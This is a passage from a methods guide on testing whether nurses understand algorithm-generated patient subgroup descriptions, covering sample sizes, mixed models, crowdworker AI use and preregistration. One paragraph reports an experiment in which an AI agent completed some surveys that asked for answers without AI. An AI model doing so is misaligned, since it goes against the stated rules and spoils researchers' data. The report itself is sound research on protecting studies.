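| Discharge nurses | Nurses like these can apply the descriptions. | They were tired or in a hurry, as they may also be at work. |
| Nursing students | People with some training can apply them. | They lacked experience on a ward. |
| Crowdworkers | The wording is clear to members of the public. | They didn't know the medical terms or didn't try. |

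Crowdworkers can help find confusing sentences before the nurses see them. If most crowdworkers can apply a description, most nurses probably can too. But a study of crowdworkers alone supports claims only about crowdworkers. In *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman (2023) examined 220 user studies published from 2012 to 2022 and found that most papers drew conclusions about people outside the population they studied. Among the quantitative studies, they found no sign that those with broader conclusions had larger samples.

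Readers also need to know how the participants are connected to the researchers. Suh and colleagues found that many papers didn't report this, or participants' education, expertise or workplace. A nurse who helped build the algorithm has a reason to want it to succeed, so the study should leave her out.

A pilot can reveal whether participants understand the task. In a 2025 pilot, Stringham and colleagues trusted only two of six crowdworkers from the recruitment platform Prolific. Participants' explanations of their choices revealed the problem. Some explanations were nonsense, and some participants wrongly assumed that they could consult other resources.

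Six people are too few to judge crowdworkers in general, because with a result of two out of six, the true share could be anywhere from about 4% to 78%. But the researchers would have missed the problem if they had collected only people's choices, so a pilot should ask participants to explain their answers. Recruiting acquaintances instead of crowdworkers, as Stringham and colleagues did, makes the task easier to explain, but acquaintances may try harder than strangers.

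### Training, checks and pay

The nurses need to practise the task on examples unrelated to the hospital's subgroups. They could start with a description of library books, such as "long novels that readers return late", sort four books and then learn the right answers. Everyone should get the same training, whichever algorithm's descriptions they will see.

A comprehension check should cover the instructions, for example by asking nurses whether they are supposed to judge who belongs to the group or who will be readmitted. It should not test sorting. Suppose 40 of 100 people fail a sorting check and are excluded, and the other 60 go on to score 90%. If the 40 would have scored 50% by guessing, the average for all 100 would be 74%, so reporting 90% would overstate how well people like these understand the descriptions.

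Nurses should take part during paid working hours. For people recruited elsewhere, Cabrera and colleagues paid $2 for 15 minutes, or $8 an hour, and Stringham and colleagues paid at least $12 an hour. Cabrera and colleagues considered a bonus for accuracy but decided against it. Their unaided participants judged 56% of hotel reviews correctly, compared with 51% in an earlier study that paid a bonus. This suggests that a bonus isn't essential, although the two groups may have differed in other ways. Researchers should also pay people whose answers they later exclude, as Cabrera and colleagues did, because a failed check doesn't prove that someone was careless.

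### Crowdworkers who answer with AI

A crowdworker can paste the description and the patient into a chatbot, in which case the study measures the chatbot's performance instead of the person's understanding. Suppose that people working without a chatbot sort patients correctly 50% of the time with the current algorithm and 70% with the new one, and that a chatbot is always correct. If 8% of participants use one for every question, the measured rates become 54% and 72%. If 84% do, the rates become 92% and 95%, and the difference shrinks from 20 points to about 3.

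In an experiment in July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey about drones on two recruitment platforms. They flagged people who said they had used AI, who had both copied the survey's text and pasted in text from elsewhere, or who had pasted something for every written answer. They flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 84% of 49 on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

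The flags are not proof, since the researchers could not know for certain who had used AI. The flags also covered only written answers. Someone who photographs a yes-or-no question and clicks the answer a chatbot gives leaves no pasted text, so such methods could miss much of the AI use in a sorting test.

Other surveys suggest the practice is widespread. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, 34% of participants said they had used language models to help answer open-ended survey questions. The study surveyed about 800 people on Prolific, according to an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business. This figure is compatible with the 8% because it counts people who had ever done so, while Xu and Malkin looked for AI use in one short survey.

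*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, and 44 had noticed some that came from AI. The others may have received none or failed to spot them. People who worry about AI-written answers were probably more likely to respond to the survey.

Common safeguards have mixed results:

- Speed is a poor guide. Of the 44 researchers, 28 had treated unusually fast completion as a sign of AI use. But the people Xu and Malkin flagged took a median of about 10 minutes, compared with 6 for the others. This difference was not statistically significant, but it gives no reason to think that AI users finish early.
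- Comprehension checks catch some careless people. Only 67% of flagged participants passed one, compared with 91% of the others, although the chatbots that Xu and Malkin tried all answered it correctly. Perhaps some participants used AI for the written questions and clicked through the rest at random.
- Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk didn't solve the problem. In that version, 29% of responses were of low quality, such as a "yes" to a question that called for an explanation.
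- Asking people to promise not to use AI may help. The share flagged on Prolific fell from 8% to zero, but with 50 people in each group, this could be chance.

The request also deterred some AI agents that can fill in surveys on their own. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin tested three agents on a survey version that asked for answers without AI. Claude and Gemini refused all 30 times, and Perplexity completed 7 of its 30 attempts. These products change quickly, so a new study should repeat the test with current ones.

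The hospital can avoid most of these problems by having its nurses take the test in a supervised room without phones. If researchers have to use crowdworkers, Velutharambath and colleagues advise publishing the rules for removing suspect answers and comparing the results with and without those answers.

### How many people the study needs

Peters and Carman found that most studies gave no reason for their sample size. To calculate a sample size, researchers need to choose the smallest difference worth detecting, the risk of a false alarm they will accept, and the power, which is the chance of detecting that difference if it exists. They usually choose a 5% risk and 80% power.

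The hospital wants to detect a difference of 20 points. On yes-or-no questions, people who understand nothing still get about 50% right, so the researchers plan for 50% with the current algorithm and 70% with the new one. The average of these is 60%, and the number of independent answers needed in each condition is:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3)]² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 93

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. If the true rates were 70% and 90%, about 62 answers would be enough, so planning for 50% and 70% is cautious.

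It would be wasteful to recruit 93 nurses for one answer each. But 12 answers from the same nurse give less information than 12 answers from different nurses, because a careful nurse tends to do well on all of them. The correlation between answers from the same person measures how strong this tendency is. If it is 0.1, the researchers multiply the number of answers by:

1 + (12 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.1

They then need about 195 answers, or 17 nurses, in each condition. If the correlation is 0.3, the multiplier is 4.3 and they need 34 nurses in each condition. A pilot can give a rough idea of which correlation is closer to the true value.

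The required sample size counts only the people who remain after exclusions. *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (2025) calculated a minimum of 750 people and recruited 1,401. After removing those who answered too fast, failed an attention check or admitted answering at random, it had 759.

### Subgroups are a sample too

The calculation so far assumes that every subgroup from the same algorithm is equally easy to understand. But nurses might sort 95% of patients correctly for one description and 50% for another. The hospital wants to know about all the subgroups the algorithm finds, and the test includes only a sample of them.

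Suppose each condition has ten different subgroups, and the true rates vary between subgroups with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the average is 70%, roughly two thirds of subgroups then lie between 50% and 90%. Even if the researchers knew the exact rate for each of the 20 subgroups they tested, the difference between the two algorithms would still be uncertain by:

1.96 × 0.2 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 0.175

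An observed advantage of 17 points could therefore come entirely from which subgroups the researchers happened to draw. Adding nurses wouldn't reduce this risk, because they would all read the same 20 descriptions. With a true difference of 20 points, power would be at most about 61%, however many nurses took part. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* explains that when people respond to a sample of materials, power usually approaches a ceiling that depends on the materials and can be low.

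If the researchers ignore this variation in their analysis, adding nurses makes a false positive more likely. Suppose the two algorithms are equally good, with an average of 60% correct. With 17 nurses and ten subgroups per condition, the analysis would wrongly find a significant difference roughly 20% of the time instead of 5%. With 170 nurses, it would do so more than 60% of the time, because the added precision makes chance differences between the two sets of subgroups more likely to reach significance.

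*Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* points out that most researchers would object to a brain-imaging study that compared five highly variable people with five others, yet many routinely do the same with the pictures or words they show.

The solution is to test more subgroups. With the same assumptions, the study needs approximately these numbers for 80% power:

| Subgroups per condition | Nurses per condition |
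|---|---|
| 10 | No number is enough |
| 20 | 75 |
| 30 | 35 |
| 40 | 27 |

The hospital could use 30 subgroups and 40 nurses per condition, which leaves a few nurses to spare. Each nurse reads three descriptions and sorts four patients for each, so four nurses read each description. *Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs* discusses giving each person only some of the materials, since a long session could tire people and make their answers less valid.

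If 80 nurses are too many, each nurse could work with both algorithms. The hospital would then need about half as many nurses, but each session would take twice as long. Johnson and colleagues did something similar by showing every student galleries from all three of their sources, in random order and with a different kind of object for each source.

Two conditions should use the same subgroups when possible. In the comparison between the language model's sentences and a senior nurse's, a subgroup that is hard to understand in one version is probably hard in the other, so much of the variation between subgroups cancels out. Two algorithms that find different subgroups can't be compared this way.

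The number of observations needed also depends on the size of the difference the study is meant to detect. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018) recommends at least 1,600 observations per condition for reaction-time experiments, such as 40 people responding to 40 words. Differences in reaction time are often tiny, but the hospital is looking for a large difference in accuracy, so it can manage with 480 answers. When descriptions are the unit of analysis, smaller effects likewise require more descriptions. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) had 25 or 30 explanations per dataset, enough for 80% power only if the correlation between an automatic score and people's ratings was at least 0.5.

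*Stimulus Plots* (Simonsohn, 2025) argues that five to ten materials can be more than enough in many situations if researchers choose them carefully to rule out other explanations. The usual advice is to use dozens or even hundreds. A small set makes sense for an experiment about why something happens, such as whether people sort badly because a sentence leaves out the age limit. The hospital's claim is about everything the algorithm produces, so testing it takes a larger sample of materials.

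A simulation can replace these formulas when the design is more complicated. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) fitted a statistical model to a pilot with 57 people. It kept the pilot's estimates of how much results varied but replaced the estimated effects with those the study aimed to detect. It then simulated studies with 100 to 500 participants and found that 300 would give more than 80% power. The hospital could run similar simulations that also vary the number of subgroups.

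### Analysing the answers

The analysis has to allow for differences between nurses and between subgroups at the same time. A mixed model does this. For each answer, it estimates:

log-odds of a right answer = starting level + effect of the algorithm + this nurse's skill + this subgroup's ease

The model predicts the log-odds of a correct answer, which is the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. This keeps the predicted chances between 0% and 100%. The model also treats the nurses and subgroups in the study as samples from larger populations and estimates how much each population varies. The margin of error for the algorithm's effect then includes the uncertainty from sampling both nurses and subgroups.

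The terms for skill and ease are called random intercepts, because each nurse and subgroup gets its own starting point. If the same subgroups appear in two conditions, the model may also need random slopes, which let the difference between the conditions vary across subgroups. For example, the senior nurse's wording may help a lot with one rule and not at all with another. *Intuitive Logic Revisited*, a paper about human reasoning, explains that older methods could handle only one such source of variation in a single analysis, usually people.

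Each nurse should see the descriptions and patients in a new random order. If all the nurses saw them in the same order, the researchers couldn't tell whether nurses did badly on the last description because it was hard or because they were tired.

The average can hide important differences between subgroups, so Simonsohn recommends plotting the result for each one. In an example he reanalysed, people read 20 pairs of stories and judged whether it was acceptable to reveal someone's secret. On average, they found it more acceptable when the person had acted intentionally, but nearly half of the pairs showed no effect. The largest effect came from a story about self-harm, where readers may have wanted to get the person help. In the hospital study, a similar plot might show that the new algorithm's advantage comes from a few subgroups defined by age alone.

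The hospital has one main question, which it tests at the 5% level. It also has several secondary questions, such as whether nurses can restate the descriptions. Each extra test raises the chance of a false alarm, and the Holm correction limits that risk. With three secondary tests, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05 ÷ 3, the next below 0.05 ÷ 2 and the last below 0.05, and the researchers stop at the first failure. If the p-values are 0.012, 0.020 and 0.300, the first two pass. Under the simpler Bonferroni correction, which requires each p-value to be below 0.05 ÷ 3, the second would have failed. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) used the Holm correction for its follow-up comparisons.

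### Decisions to fix before the study starts

Researchers who have seen the results can nearly always find a reason to drop a participant who weakens their claim or switch to a measure that supports it better. To preregister a study, they publish a dated plan before seeing any results, stating the claim, main measure, sample size, exclusions and analysis. They can still change the plan or explore the data further, but readers can see which choices they made in advance.

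Participants should not be excluded because of their answers to the test questions. Cabrera and colleagues removed three people who scored below 10%, when the next lowest score was 35%. Removing so few people probably made little difference. But a nurse who gets every patient wrong may have misread the description, which is what the hospital needs to find out. Better reasons to exclude a nurse are that she or he left early, took part twice or had already seen the new algorithm's output.

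Written answers need more protection from bias, because a researcher who hopes the new algorithm will do better may score the answers about its subgroups more generously. Someone else should remove the names of the algorithms and shuffle the answers before two people score them separately, using a key written in advance. If they disagree, a third person should decide. Dropping the disputed answers could bias the comparison, because it would remove many of the vague ones, which may be more common with one of the algorithms.

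### A sample question sheet and scoring rule

Each nurse gets three sheets like this one, with the questions about patients in random order. This sheet starts with the description "Older patients living alone who go home just before the weekend", followed by "About 30 in 100 of these patients were readmitted, compared with 12 in 100 of all patients".

| Question | Right answer | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
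| 1. How well do you understand this description, from 1 to 7? | None | To compare confidence with accuracy |
| 2. A woman of 84 who lives alone went home on a Friday. Does she belong to the group? | Yes | Typical member |
| 3. A man of 71 who lives alone went home on a Friday. Does he belong? | Yes | Member close to the age limit |
| 4. A woman of 79 who lives alone went home on a Thursday. Does she belong? | No | Near miss |
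| 5. A man of 52 who lives with his wife went home on a Tuesday. Does he belong? | No | Patient whom no description covers |
| 6. In your own words, who belongs to the group? | Older people who live alone and go home on a Friday | Restating |
| 7. Is a patient in this group more likely to be readmitted or not to be? | Not to be | Reading the rate |
| 8. Would these patients come back less often if they went home on a Monday? | The finding doesn't say | Recognising the limits of the finding |

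The options for question 8 are "yes", "no" and "the finding doesn't say". *Explanation Navigator* included questions like this because people may read an explanation correctly and still draw conclusions that it can't support.

The main score is the number of right answers to questions 2 to 5 on all three sheets, divided by 12. A blank counts as wrong. The written answer to question 6 gets one point if it includes every condition in the rule and adds no others, and zero otherwise. "Elderly" is acceptable for the age condition, because the nurse never saw the number 70. Questions 7 and 8 have their own scores, and the confidence rating doesn't count towards any score.

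Some nurses will probably get question 4 wrong because a Thursday can seem "just before the weekend". The answer still counts as an error, since the nurse would put the wrong patient on the list. If several nurses make the same mistake, the hospital should add the word "Friday" to the sentence and test the new version on other nurses.

### What to report

A reader should be able to judge the result and repeat the study from the published account. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends that a repeat use new materials as well as new people, so another hospital should draw its own 30 subgroups from each algorithm. The report on the first study should include:

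- the claim, the smallest useful difference and a link to the dated plan, with any changes to it;
- how many subgroups each algorithm returned, how the researchers drew the sample, and every description and test patient they used;
- who or what wrote the descriptions in each condition, and with what instructions;
- participants' jobs, experience, pay and connection to the researchers;
- how many people the researchers recruited, how many they excluded under each rule, and how many they analysed;
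- the reasons for both sample sizes, people and subgroups;
- the training, the checks and the precautions against AI use, with results before and after removing suspect answers;
- the difference between the conditions with its margin of error, and the accuracy for members, near misses and other outsiders;
- the result for each subgroup;
- every secondary test, including those that found nothing;
- the kinds of readers, descriptions and tasks to which the conclusion applies.
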